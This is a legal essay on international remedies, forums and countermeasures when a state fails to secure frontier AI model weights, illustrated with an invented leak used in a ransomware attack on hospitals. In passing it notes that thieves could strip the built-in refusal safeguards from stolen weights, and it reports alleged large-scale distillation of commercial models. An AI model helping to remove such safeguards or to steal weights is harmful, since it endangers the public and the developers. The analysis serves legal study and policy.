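# Remedies and forums when a state fails to secure AI model weights

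## The duty, the breach and who may complain

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies the file that holds them can run the model. For frontier models, the most capable systems, producing that file can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of the leading companies keep it secret. A government with such a company on its territory, the host state, may owe other governments a duty to protect the weights from theft. If it breaches that duty, general rules of international law govern what it must do to make amends, what pressure other states may put on it, and which court or other body, if any, can hear the complaint. No state is known to have used those rules over stolen weights, and scholars have done little of the groundwork. Tran (2026) observes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that research on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing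 harm and has neglected compensation and liability, particularly for harm that crosses borders.

### What a thief takes

Someone who steals weights leaves the original in place, but the developer loses control over who else can run the model, and that control is very hard to regain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, explains this difficulty for weights that developers publish on purpose. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can post it again. The same is true of stolen weights once they spread. Before then, police who find the thief's server could seize it, though they could hardly be sure that no other copy existed.

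The developer also can't correct a stolen model, because it can't update a copy it doesn't control. Many of the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests are part of the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but warns that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts an estimate that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers, has already happened on a large scale. US agencies have accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to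 eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation imitates a model's abilities without access to its weights, so a duty to secure weights would not cover it unless the states that drafted the duty said so.

### Where a duty could come from

No treaty in force appears to require states to secure model weights. Governments have made political commitments on cyber security, but these are not legally binding. The only candidate for a binding duty today is custom, and states disagree about it. Custom is the law that grows out of what states regularly do in the belief that the law requires it.

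The best-known political commitment dates from 2015, when a UN group of government experts, including experts from Russia, China and Western states, agreed that a government should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for computer operations that break international law. The experts labelled this a voluntary, non-binding norm. Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (ILC Articles), which are not a treaty but are widely relied on by courts, a state incurs responsibility only if it breaches an international obligation. A government that made a non-binding pledge to guard weights and then did nothing would therefore owe no reparation, though it would face protests and perhaps lose some cooperation.

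A treaty clause would remove that difficulty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals and recommends a treaty with compulsory information security audits for models above a set amount of training computation. This is still a proposal. The Council of Europe adopted a binding AI convention in 2024, but its drafters deliberately kept its principles general. A new clause also would not cover leaks that happened before it bound the state, because under Article 13 of the ILC Articles a state is responsible only for breaching obligations that bound it at the time.

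The customary rule of due diligence requires a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm to other states, but not to guarantee success. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, stated one version in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 and applied the same standard to climate harm in its 2025 advisory opinion. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, separate two rules that other writers often merge. The Corfu Channel rule forbids a state to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. The no-harm rule requires a state to prevent significant harm across its borders, even from lawful activities. They argue that both rules apply to computer networks by default, because general international law covers every activity that states have not exempted.

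*The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* (Kreuzer 2024), which covers state practice up to May 2024, lists France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the members of the African Union among those that accept harm prevention as a binding rule. Denmark took the same view in 2023. Argentina denies that the rule binds states in cyberspace. Israel sees only voluntary cooperation between national response teams, and the UK has pointed to unresolved differences over whether any such obligation exists. The count is uncertain because Coco and de Souza Dias list Australia and South Korea as supporters, while Kreuzer puts both with the states that find the idea relevant but do not yet treat it as binding.

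Kreuzer concludes that states have largely approved the cyber due diligence rule, which seems fair by number of states. But American companies hold most of the leading closed weights, and according to Kreuzer's evidence, the United States had mentioned cyber due diligence mainly as protecting one's own networks and had not accepted it as an obligation to others.

Some of the resistance concerns states' capacity to comply. Bolivia has argued that a state should not be liable where it lacks the technology to control a private attacker. Kreuzer replies that the standard already varies with a state's capacity. The objection is weak for model weights anyway, because a state that hosts a frontier developer is unlikely to lack technical skill. Its government also has access to classified threat intelligence that, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, private developers do not.

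The more serious problem is that a state could accept the Corfu Channel rule and still deny that it covers weights. The rule usually concerns an attack launched from or through one state's territory against another. When a gang copies weights from a data centre, the immediate victim is a company in the host state. Other states suffer later, when somebody uses the copy, perhaps from servers on another continent. The Corfu Channel rule fits that sequence badly. The no-harm rule fits better because it concerns the risk that an activity creates for others, and keeping a dangerous model under weak security creates such a risk.

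Kreuzer offers some support for this reading, arguing that due diligence obliges states to protect their own critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. A government could treat frontier developers as critical infrastructure too. But Kreuzer says only that appropriate IT security standards may be emerging as a legal minimum, and classes other protective measures as soft law, meaning non-binding guidance.

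*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) offers another possible basis for a duty. It argues that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against grave harm, though the paper accepts that the principle's exact legal content is disputed. Because the paper is concerned with human extinction, its argument would help most with a model that could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe on that scale, and much less where the harm is ordinary crime.

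### An invented leak

The following case is invented. An auditor warns a government that a frontier developer on its territory guards its weights poorly, and the government ignores the warning. A criminal group copies the weights, and the copy is then used in a ransomware attack on hospitals in another state, in which the hospitals' computers are locked until they pay. The attack costs $400 million. A second version differs only in that the thief is the intelligence service of a third state. In both versions, it is assumed that a duty bound the host state and that the other side has proved the breach.

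Lawyers would divide the rules in this case into primary and secondary. Primary rules set out a state's obligations, here to take reasonable care of the weights on its territory, and secondary rules set out the consequences of a breach. The ILC Articles contain only secondary rules, so they do not themselves impose a duty to secure weights. They apply whether that duty comes from a treaty or from custom, but Article 55 allows states to replace them with special rules, for example by specifying the consequences of a breach in a treaty.

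The host state answers for the omission of its own officials, who had a warning and did nothing to prevent the theft. Under Article 8, it would answer for the gang's conduct only if the gang had acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Nor does it answer automatically for the developer's carelessness, since a private company is not normally an organ of the state. The lack of a domestic statute requiring the officials to act would not be a defence, because under Articles 3 and 32 a state's own law does not excuse a breach of international law.

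In the variant, the third state is responsible for the conduct of its intelligence service, which is a state organ under Article 4. It is less clear whether copying the file broke international law. Coco and de Souza Dias record the view that merely extracting data may not, in many circumstances, violate another state's sovereign rights. If the host state had a duty to prevent theft by anyone, that duty applies whether or not the copying was itself unlawful. But the thief's identity affects how much anyone could reasonably expect of the host state, because precautions that would defeat a gang might not defeat a major intelligence service. Due diligence, as Denmark puts it, is an obligation of conduct, not of result, so a host state that took every reasonable measure and still lost the weights would not be in breach.

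The audit warning would matter a great deal in a real dispute. According to Coco and de Souza Dias, the Corfu Channel rule applies once a state knows, or should have known, of the harmful act. A warning about weak security would make it much harder for the state to plead ignorance, even though it is not the same as knowledge of a particular theft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring companies to tell their government how they protect weights from theft. Such reports would strengthen a later claim against the host state, which gives a government worried about liability a poor reason not to ask for them. Kreuzer's reading of due diligence partly closes that loophole, because it requires a state to use the sources of information it has and to set up certain basic ones, for instance by placing reporting duties on private bodies.

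### Is poor security a breach by itself?

If the government had ignored the warning but no thief had come, then on the more widely held view it would not yet have broken a duty to prevent. Under Article 14(3) of the ILC Articles, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. The ICJ took the same view of the duty to prevent genocide in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia. As Kreuzer reads the court's 2015 judgment on a border dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, a state can breach its procedural duties of diligence through negligence alone, but it breaches the substantive duty to prevent harm only when harm follows.

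Several judges have objected. In the 2015 case Judge Donoghue wrote that a failure of diligence at the planning stage can make a state responsible before any material damage occurs, and that damage affects how much the state owes. Kreuzer partly agrees with the critics and would let negligence suffice where it is hard to tell when, or whether, significant harm has occurred, as it often is with cyber operations. Coco and de Souza Dias accept that the Corfu Channel rule carries no sanction until harm occurs. They suggest that this may encourage states to keep trying to prevent harm, because a state that averts it in time escapes responsibility.

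For weights, the critics have the better policy argument. A rule that comes into operation only after the copy has spread comes into operation when the most useful remedy has gone. But an argument about what the law should be will not necessarily persuade a court, and states that want an earlier trigger would do better to write one. The wording of the primary rule decides the matter:

| What the duty requires | When the host state breaches it | In the invented case |
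|---|---|---|
| Keep listed safeguards in place, or act on audit findings by a deadline | When it fails to do so | On the day the deadline passes, with or without a theft |
| Take reasonable measures to prevent theft of frontier weights | When a theft happens and the measures fell short | When the group copies the file |
| Take reasonable measures to prevent significant harm to other states | On the prevailing view, when the harm happens and the measures fell short | When the attack reaches the hospitals |

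The customary no-harm rule corresponds to the bottom row. Anyone relying on it would probably have to wait for the hospitals to fail, even if they already had the audit report.

### Injured states and other states

The ILC Articles limit which states can bring a claim. Under Article 42, a state is injured if the host state owed the duty to it individually, as under a treaty between the two. It is also injured if the host state owed the duty to a group of states, or to the international community as a whole, and the breach specially affects it. The state whose hospitals were damaged should qualify on either basis. If the attack had damaged hospitals in several countries, each could claim separately under Article 46.

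Article 42 also covers a breach that radically changes the position of all the other states to which the duty is owed, as regards their own further performance. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since each party limits its weapons only because the others do. A leak might qualify if the parties had agreed to secure one particular class of model, because once such a model was on the open internet, the others would be guarding something anyone could download. The argument would be much weaker if the treaty covered all frontier weights, including those of models not yet trained, because the remaining parties would still have plenty to protect.

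An injured state must first give the host state notice of its claim. It may then demand that the host state end any continuing breach, offer assurances against repetition if the circumstances call for them, and make full reparation. Only an injured state has a clear right under the Articles to take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful and are meant to push the host state back into compliance.

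Under Article 48, a state that has suffered no injury of its own may complain if the host state owed the duty to the international community as a whole, or if the host state owed it to a group that includes the complaining state and the duty protects a collective interest of that group. Like an injured state, the complaining state may demand an end to the breach and assurances that it will not be repeated. It may also claim reparation, but only in the interest of the injured state or of those the duty was meant to benefit. In the invented case, a government whose hospitals were unharmed could insist that the host state fix its security and pay the $400 million to the state that was hit, but it could not claim a share. Article 54 leaves open whether it could also take countermeasures.

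Under customary law alone, a state that was not itself injured would have trouble getting even that far. Denmark's position paper supports such a state by describing due diligence as protecting the interests of another state "or the international community as a whole", but one government's position does not make a customary rule. A treaty could settle the point in one sentence declaring that its security obligations protect a common interest of all the parties. If the treaty also imposed a duty to act on audit findings, any party could complain about an ignored warning before anyone had stolen the weights.

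## What the host state would owe in reparation

A state that breaches an international obligation owes reparation from that moment, even if no other state has yet complained. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) sets out what the state owes in Articles 29 to 39 and illustrates the rules with earlier disputes, many of them about ships, embassies and seized property. Applying these rules to a file that anyone can copy requires much reasoning by analogy. The host state would fairly clearly have to repair its security and acknowledge its failure. It is much less clear whether it would have to pay for the attack on the hospitals, because the injured state would probably have to prove that better security would have prevented the loss.

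### Ending the breach

Under Article 29, the host state must keep performing the duty it has broken, even after it pays for the leak. If the stolen model is now freely available, the duty still covers the developer's other models, including unreleased ones.

Article 30 requires the host state to stop the wrongful act if it is continuing. Whether the breach continues while copies circulate depends on Article 14(3), under which a breach of a duty to prevent an event lasts as long as the event continues and remains contrary to the duty. The International Law Commission gives the example of the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which the breach lasted as long as a Canadian smelter emitted fumes that damaged land in the United States. A duty to prevent the publication of certain information, which the Commission considers in a footnote, is a much closer match for a duty to secure weights, although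 copies passing from one computer to another do rather resemble the fumes. The Commission explains that a breach of the duty to prevent publication would not necessarily continue, because publication may defeat the whole point of the duty. It also distinguishes an act that continues from an act whose effects continue, such as torture that has ended but whose victim may suffer for years.

On this reasoning, the host state breaches a simple duty to prevent theft once, when the gang copies the file. The later spread of the copies may increase the compensation, but it does not prolong the breach. If a treaty also obliged the host state to contain a leak, each day of inaction after the theft would be part of the breach. The Commission discussed such a duty in its separate work on hazardous activities. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*,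 recounts that Julio Barbosa, who then led the work, proposed that states should make operators contain or minimise the harm after an accident. The Commission did not approve the proposal in 1994 but did in 1995.

Even under a simple duty, the host state would have to fix the security flaw that the auditor reported, because it must still protect the weights it holds. The injured state would find it harder to demand a search for the copies under Article 30. This matters because Article 30's duty to end a continuing breach has no proportionality limit, whereas a state can refuse restitution if the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit.

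The injured state may also ask for assurances and guarantees of non-repetition. An assurance is usually a promise, while a guarantee involves some preventive measure. Outside audits of the host state's developers would be an obvious guarantee to request, but a court might not order them. In the LaGrand case of 2001, Germany complained that the United States had failed to tell two detained Germans about their right to consular help. The ICJ accepted an American commitment to carry out its own compliance measures as a sufficient general assurance. The court also said what the United States would have to do after certain future breaches, but let it choose the means. The Trail Smelter tribunal went further and specified measures that the smelter had to adopt.

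A host state would offer its own reforms and cite LaGrand, in which the United States persuaded the court that a promise was enough. The host state would find that harder because it had ignored its last auditor. Still, a court would be unlikely to order foreign inspections of a frontier developer, and states are more likely to agree to something like that in a settlement.

### Did the breach cause the loss?

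Article 31 requires full reparation for the injury that the breach caused. The standard comes from the Factory at Chorzów case of 1928, in which the ICJ's predecessor held that reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act. Injury includes moral damage, such as grief or an affront to a state's dignity, and a state can sometimes obtain some form of reparation without having lost money. Barbosa took a narrower view in the work on hazardous activities. According to Pemmaraju, he would have allowed an affected state redress only if harm had resulted from a failure of due diligence. A state that wants compensation must in any case show causation. In the invented case, it must show that the host state's inaction led to the theft and that the theft led to the losses at the hospitals.

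The 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia shows how demanding the first part can be. The ICJ held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys in July 1995. Serbia could not escape that finding by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway. For compensation, however, the Court required a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between Serbia's failure and the injury. The Court declared the breach but awarded Bosnia no money, because it was not sufficiently certain that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty.

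Applied to weights, the test is whether the theft would still have happened if the host state had acted on the audit. If the gang used the weakness that the auditor had described, and a routine repair would have fixed it, the injured state has a good argument. If the gang bribed an employee and the audit covered only software, the argument is poor. If an intelligence service stole the weights, the host state would say that such a capable attacker would have found another way in, and it might well be right. The host state could then have clearly breached its duty and still owe nothing for the damage.

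In the Corfu Channel case, by contrast, the ICJ ordered Albania to pay the whole of Britain's claim after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it held that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. The two judgments can be reconciled because a warning would very probably have kept the ships away from the mines, whereas nobody could say with confidence what Serbian pressure on the Bosnian Serb forces would have achieved. The injured state's lawyers would therefore try to show that acting on the audit would have been as effective as warning the ships.

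The gang's part in the theft would not by itself break the causal chain. The International Law Commission compares Corfu Channel with the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, which Iran failed to protect from students who initially acted on their own. In neither case did the other culprit's role reduce the responsibility of the state that had failed to act. The Commission thinks this should apply even more strongly when the other culprit is a private person, who, unlike a second state, could not be held separately responsible under these rules. A duty to prevent theft would be of little use if the thief's involvement excused the state that failed to prevent it.

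The attack on the hospitals is further removed from the state's failure to secure the weights. Tribunals have variously asked whether such harm was direct, proximate or foreseeable. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that a state cannot easily describe an outsider's use of well-known weaknesses in an AI system as an unforeseeable intervening act, and that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation. Marques is writing about AI systems that states themselves deploy, so the argument has to be extended somewhat to cover a stolen model. But ransomware gangs have attacked hospitals for years, and a government that hosts frontier developers could hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. A tribunal may also ask whether the rule was meant to prevent this kind of harm. A treaty drafted to address biological weapons would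 give the hospitals a weaker claim than one that mentioned cyberattacks.

In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ held that a state answers for its own failure to regulate private emitters, as Columbia Law School's *Doing the utmost* (2025) explains. That supports treating the ignored audit as the host state's own failure too. For reparation, the Court still required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. It accepted that this link is harder to establish for climate change than for local pollution, though not impossible, and said it must be assessed case by case. It also separated the question of whether climate change caused a particular event from the question of how far a particular state was responsible for the resulting damage.

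A claim over leaked weights would need a similar division of the damage. The injured state would have to show that the attackers used the stolen model, and then how much of the damage resulted. The first may be harder to prove, because attackers who run a model on their own machines may leave no record of which model they used. The host state would also argue that the theft made no difference because the attackers could have done the same damage with a model that anyone may lawfully download.

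An injured state might try to move the burden of proof to the host state, since the host state and its developer hold most of the evidence about how the weights were stolen. The Armed Activities case, which the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) brought against Uganda over the war of 1998 to 2003, offers some support. Fietta's *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million*, a law firm's summary, notes that the Court affirmed the general need for a causal link but made an exception for Ituri, a district that Uganda had occupied. There, Uganda had to show that a particular injury did not result from its failure to meet its obligations as an occupier. But the Court connected this shift to military occupation, and a tribunal would need a reason to extend it to peacetime regulation.

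### Restitution

Restitution comes first among the forms of reparation. Article 35 requires the host state to restore the situation that existed before the breach, unless that is materially impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution instead of compensation. For leaked weights, full restitution would mean deleting every stolen copy, which may be feasible before the copies spread but not afterwards.

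If full restitution is impossible, Article 35 still requires the host state to provide whatever restitution remains possible. The state might have to search for copies on its own territory, answer foreign requests for evidence promptly, and require the developer to supply technical details that would help investigators recognise the model. Under Article 32, it could not use its own trade secrets law as a reason to withhold those details. It could not search computers in another country without that country's consent, so its duty regarding copies held abroad would be limited to assistance.

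Third parties may complicate restitution. In the Forests of Central Rhodopia case, the arbitrator declined to order the return of some forests, partly because other people had since acquired rights in them. A company that unknowingly built a product on a stolen model might rely on that decision. But the International Law Commission treats good faith as relevant, and a buyer of frontier weights seems unlikely to stay ignorant of their origin for long.

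Some injured states might prefer to receive the weights, so that their security agencies could study the model their attackers were using, but restitution would probably not entitle them to that. In the Commission's view, restitution should not give an injured state more than performance of the duty would have given it, where the claim is not for the return of its own people, property or territory. If the host state had done its duty, the weights would have stayed with the developer. The host state could still offer supervised access as part of a settlement.

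### Compensation

Because restitution will so often fail, reparation would mostly have to take the form of compensation. Article 36 covers any damage that can be assessed in money, whether the state or its nationals suffered it, so a claim could include losses at both public and private hospitals. The obvious losses are lost income and the cost of restoring computer systems and treating patients elsewhere. If patients died, their families' losses would count too. In the Lusitania case, the umpire calculated these losses by adding what the dead person would probably have contributed to the family, the value of that person's care and services, and a reasonable sum for the survivors' suffering.

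Some government expenses may be harder to recover. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed the cost of finding and removing the debris. The Soviet Union settled for about half, without admitting liability. Tracing copies of a model is a similar kind of clean-up. But in the M/V "Saiga" case of 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea refused to compensate a state for the time its officials had spent dealing with the seizure of one of its ships, because that was part of their normal functions. A host state could make the same argument about the salaries of the injured state's cyber security agency. A claim for a ransom would raise the separate question of whether paying it was a reasonable way to limit the damage.

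Compensation is not meant to punish. The host state's decision to ignore the auditor would help to prove the breach, but it would not justify punitive damages, which general international law does not recognise.

The claimant also has to prove the size of its loss. The Armed Activities judgment suggests that a court can be flexible about this proof, but that the claimant may get little as a result. The International Court of Justice (2022) found that displacement in Ituri alone appeared to have affected between 100,000 and 500,000 people, but that the evidence did not establish the number with enough certainty for a separate award. It therefore included displacement in a single global sum of $225 million for all damage to persons. The Court could not calculate even the approximate extent of property damage in Ituri, but it still awarded $40 million for property, and another $60 million for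 natural resources. It set these sums within the range that the evidence indicated and took equitable considerations into account.

The $325 million total was about 3% of the DRC's claim, according to IDSA's *International Law Matters*. The DRC had asked for about $11 billion. The Phnom Penh Post's *UN court orders Uganda pay DRC 325m war compensation* reported that the judges found the DRC had not proved Uganda's direct responsibility for more than 15,000 of the hundreds of thousands of deaths. The Court also refused compensation for damage to the wider economy. A government that lost $400 million at its hospitals should therefore keep invoices and system logs, and expect little from an additional claim for lost growth or investor confidence.

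### Satisfaction and interest

Satisfaction, under Article 37, addresses injuries to the state that money cannot readily measure. It may consist of an admission of the breach, an expression of regret, a formal apology or another appropriate measure. The host state might acknowledge that it ignored the audit and discipline the officials responsible. It might also hold an inquiry, as the US Navy did in 2001 after one of its submarines collided with a Japanese fishing vessel. An inquiry could be more useful to the injured state than an apology, because the findings might supply the missing evidence about causation. That possibility gives the host state a reason to resist, and it could also object that a full public account would help future thieves.

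Article 37 rules out satisfaction that is disproportionate or humiliating. A court's declaration that the host state broke the law can itself be satisfaction, as it was for Bosnia. In the 1990 Rainbow Warrior arbitration, which arose after French agents sank a Greenpeace ship, the tribunal declined to award New Zealand compensation but condemned France's breaches. It also recommended that France pay $2 million into a fund to promote friendly relations between the two countries.

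Article 38 provides for interest only where full reparation requires it. Interest runs from the date the host state should have paid. Tribunals disagree about the rate and usually refuse compound interest. On an award of $180 million, simple interest at an assumed 5% for six years would add $54 million, and compound interest about $61 million. If the tribunal had already valued the loss at current prices, it might award no interest.

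### A worked award for the hospitals

Article 39 requires a tribunal to take account of any negligence by the injured state, or by the people or organisations on whose behalf it claims, that contributed to the injury. This rule would cover hospitals that had left a known software flaw unrepaired. Under a related principle, hospitals that had usable backups but made no reasonable effort to restore them after the attack could not recover the losses they could have avoided.

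Suppose the tribunal finds that the gang would have caused 40% of the $400 million loss with ordinary tools, and attributes the other 60%, or $240 million, to the stolen model. If it then reduces that amount by 25% for the hospitals' own negligence, the award is $180 million.

International tribunals use no such fixed formula. The International Law Commission observes that the assessment varies with the obligation, the behaviour of both sides and a concern to reach an equitable outcome. A tribunal might therefore accept every fact in the example and still choose another figure. The 60% is also open to challenge. The host state can deduct part of the loss only if that part would have happened anyway and can be separated from the rest. It cannot deduct a share merely because the gang was more to blame than the government. In the Zafiro case, which concerned looting by a ship's crew and others,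 the tribunal could not tell how much each group had taken. It held the United States liable for the whole loss but refused to add interest.

| What the tribunal finds | Award before interest |
|---|---|
| The whole loss results from the leak, and the hospitals were not negligent | $400 million |
| The whole loss results from the leak, and negligence reduces the award by 25% | $300 million |
| 60% results from the leak, and negligence reduces the award by 25% | $180 million |
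| The injured state has not shown that reasonable security would have stopped the theft | $0 |
| The gang would have done the same damage with another model | $0 |
| The attack is too remote from the leak, or outside the purpose of the duty | $0 |

A tribunal could in principle award a share of the loss equal to the chance that better security would have prevented it. If that chance was 50%, it would award $90 million of the $180 million. The test in Bosnia's case makes this difficult, because it allows compensation only if it is sufficiently certain that compliance would have prevented the harm. The court tolerated more uncertainty when it awarded global sums in Armed Activities, but mainly about how much damage there was, so those awards do not establish that a court will compensate for a lost chance of preventing harm. States drafting a treaty could avoid the problem by presuming causation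 whenever a theft follows an unrepaired audit finding, unless the host state proves otherwise.

### When another state stole the weights

If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, the injured state may have claims against two states. Where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 allows the injured state to invoke the responsibility of each, but not to recover more than its loss. Strictly speaking, the host state and the thief have done different things, since one failed to guard the weights and the other took them. The International Law Commission would judge each state on its own conduct and obligations. In Corfu Channel, Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines, and nobody suggested that this reduced Albania's responsibility.

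The injured state could therefore seek the whole $180 million from the host state, if it could prove that the host state's failure caused the loss even with so capable a thief. Copying data may not be unlawful in itself, so its better claim against the state behind the theft might be that the intelligence service carried out or directed the attack on the hospitals. A tribunal could make awards against both states, but once one had paid in full, the injured state could collect nothing more from the other.

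Article 47 leaves open whether a host state that pays could then recover from the state that stole the weights. After Nauru sued Australia over damage from phosphate mining, Australia agreed to pay an amount corresponding to the full claim, and Britain and New Zealand, which had administered the island jointly with it, later contributed. A government that denies the theft is unlikely to contribute. The Space Liability Convention has a more definite rule for some collisions. The victim may claim full compensation from either of the two launching states, which then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if their shares of fault cannot be established. A weight-security treaty could borrow that rule, although an equal split between a thief and the state it robbed would be hard to defend.

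### The developer's loss

The developer may have lost more than the hospitals, but under the rules between states probably nobody could recover that loss from the host state. A government can claim for injuries to its own nationals. The developer in the invented case is a national of the host state, which cannot bring a claim against itself. Foreign shareholders would not change this, because the ICJ held in the Barcelona Traction case of 1970 that the right to claim for a company normally belongs to the state where it is incorporated. The developer would have to claim under domestic law, and its foreign investors under any investment treaty that protected them.

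If a company keeps its weights in a data centre in another country, however, its home state could claim against the host state. The home state would still have to show that the duty to secure weights protects the owner's commercial interests, and a tribunal might decide that lost sales have little to do with a rule intended to keep dangerous models away from criminals. If the thief is an intelligence service, the host state could also claim against it on the developer's behalf, provided that the copying was unlawful.

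A claimant who got that far would find the loss difficult to value. In Corfu Channel, the ICJ awarded £700,087 for the replacement cost of a destroyer that was a total loss. The cost of retraining the model would be the wrong measure for stolen weights, because the developer still has the model and has lost only exclusive control of it. Article 36 allows compensation for lost profits insofar as the claimant can establish them, but estimating them would require assumptions about future prices, rival models and how soon the developer would have replaced this one. Tribunals have been cautious about valuations that depend on such forecasts. The developer's own poor security would also reduce the compensation under Article 39, possibly by much more than the 25% assumed for the hospitals.

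### Collecting the money

An award may take a long time. The Armed Activities judgment on reparations came more than 20 years after the DRC began the case, as the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* points out. The Court gave Uganda until September 2026 to pay, in five yearly instalments of $65 million, according to Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*.

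Britain waited much longer for Albania to pay. In December 1949, the ICJ set the compensation in Corfu Channel at £843,947, then about $2.4 million. Albania denied that the Court had the power to set the amount and refused to pay. The two governments settled only in 1992. Albania agreed to pay $2 million, and Britain agreed to the return of Albanian gold that Nazi Germany had looted and Britain had helped withhold since the war. They completed the exchange in 1996.

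## Countermeasures and other pressure an injured state may apply

If a host state refuses to pay or to repair its security, the injured state can put pressure on it without first going to court. It may take unfriendly but lawful steps, known as retorsion. It may also break one of its own obligations to the host state and justify that as a countermeasure. For leaked weights, retorsion is usually the better choice, because a countermeasure is lawful only if the host state actually breached a duty, and states disagree about whether it had one.

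The International Law Commission describes countermeasures as a feature of a decentralised system and warns that inequalities between states make abuse more likely. Inequality also affects which states can use countermeasures. A small state whose hospitals lost $400 million may have nothing to withhold that matters to a state hosting frontier AI developers.

### Retorsion

Whether an act is retorsion depends on what the state taking it has promised. A government may refuse to license exports of advanced chips to the host state, much as the United States has done with Chinese AI firms. If no treaty entitles the host state to the chips, this is retorsion. If a trade treaty guarantees the supply, the refusal breaks the treaty, and the government must justify it as a countermeasure.

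| Subject | Retorsion | Needs justification as a countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refusing export licences that no treaty requires | Refusing licences that a trade treaty guarantees |
| Data | Declining to negotiate a data-sharing treaty | Blocking transfers that an existing treaty protects |
| Servers | Limiting the host state's access to servers on one's own territory | Doing so when a treaty guarantees access |
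| Aid | Ending a voluntary programme | Withholding payments that a treaty requires |
| Diplomacy | Expelling a diplomat | Withdrawing some diplomatic privileges |

The server example comes from Slovenia, whose position paper on cyber operations dates from 2026, according to the ComplexDiscovery trade-press article *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. The diplomatic examples come from the International Law Commission. An injured state may not go further and violate the inviolability of diplomats, embassies or their documents, even as a countermeasure.

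Retorsion does not require a breach. A government could refuse to supply chips over an ignored audit before anyone had stolen the weights, or because it thought the host state's security law too weak. It could keep refusing after the host state had paid, and could openly use the refusal as punishment. Other governments could do the same, whether or not the leak had harmed them.

The main legal difficulty is trade law. Most states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), so an export ban that breaks no bilateral treaty may still break a WTO rule. When a member fails to comply with a WTO ruling, the complaining member needs the WTO's authorisation before it suspends trade concessions. It is less clear whether a member could suspend concessions over a breach unrelated to trade.

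### Taking a countermeasure, step by step

Suppose a treaty between the two states lets companies from the host state move customer data out of the injured state. The injured state wants to suspend that right until the host state repairs its security and pays for the damage to the hospitals. Articles 49 to 53 of the ILC Articles set out the conditions for this countermeasure.

Countermeasures first require a breach by the host state. Denmark accepts that a failure of due diligence can justify them. Slovenia also regards due diligence as an obligation, but thinks it requires a state only to try to stop or mitigate harmful cyber activity that it knows or ought to know about, not to take preventive steps against misuse of its territory. On that reading, ignoring the audit was probably not a breach, and the injured state would need a treaty that required prevention. If the host state were the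 United States, which has not accepted due diligence as binding in cyberspace, the dispute might never get past this first condition.

Next, under Article 52, the injured state must call on the host state to end any continuing breach and make reparation. If it has already presented its claim, it need not repeat it. It must then notify the host state that it has decided to take countermeasures, and it must offer to negotiate. It may send the demand and the notice close together or at the same time, but the host state should have some chance to reconsider.

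An injured state may take countermeasures without announcing them first if it needs to act urgently to preserve its rights. The International Law Commission gives the example of a state that quickly withdraws its money from foreign banks to escape countermeasures, and suggests that temporarily freezing the accounts could be lawful. Slovenia would also allow urgent countermeasures without warning in some cyber cases. In the first hours after a theft, an injured state might plausibly argue that it had to act at once to preserve evidence, but it would have more trouble showing that it urgently needed to suspend a data treaty to recover hospital costs.

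A countermeasure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. An injured state that suspends data transfers can resume them later, but it could not undo publishing secrets that the host state had shared under an intelligence treaty.

The ILC Articles do not require the injured state to suspend the same kind of obligation that the host state broke, although suspending a closely related one is more likely to be proportionate. Here, the closest match would be for the injured state to stop guarding its own developers' weights, but that would endanger every other country, and a countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the responsible state.

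Under Article 50, countermeasures may not affect certain obligations, including the ban on force and the protection of fundamental human rights. The injured state could not respond to an attack on its hospitals by cutting off treatment for patients in the host state. It must also follow any dispute settlement procedure that applies to the dispute. If the data treaty requires arbitration of such disputes, the injured state cannot suspend the arbitration clause when it suspends the rest of the treaty.

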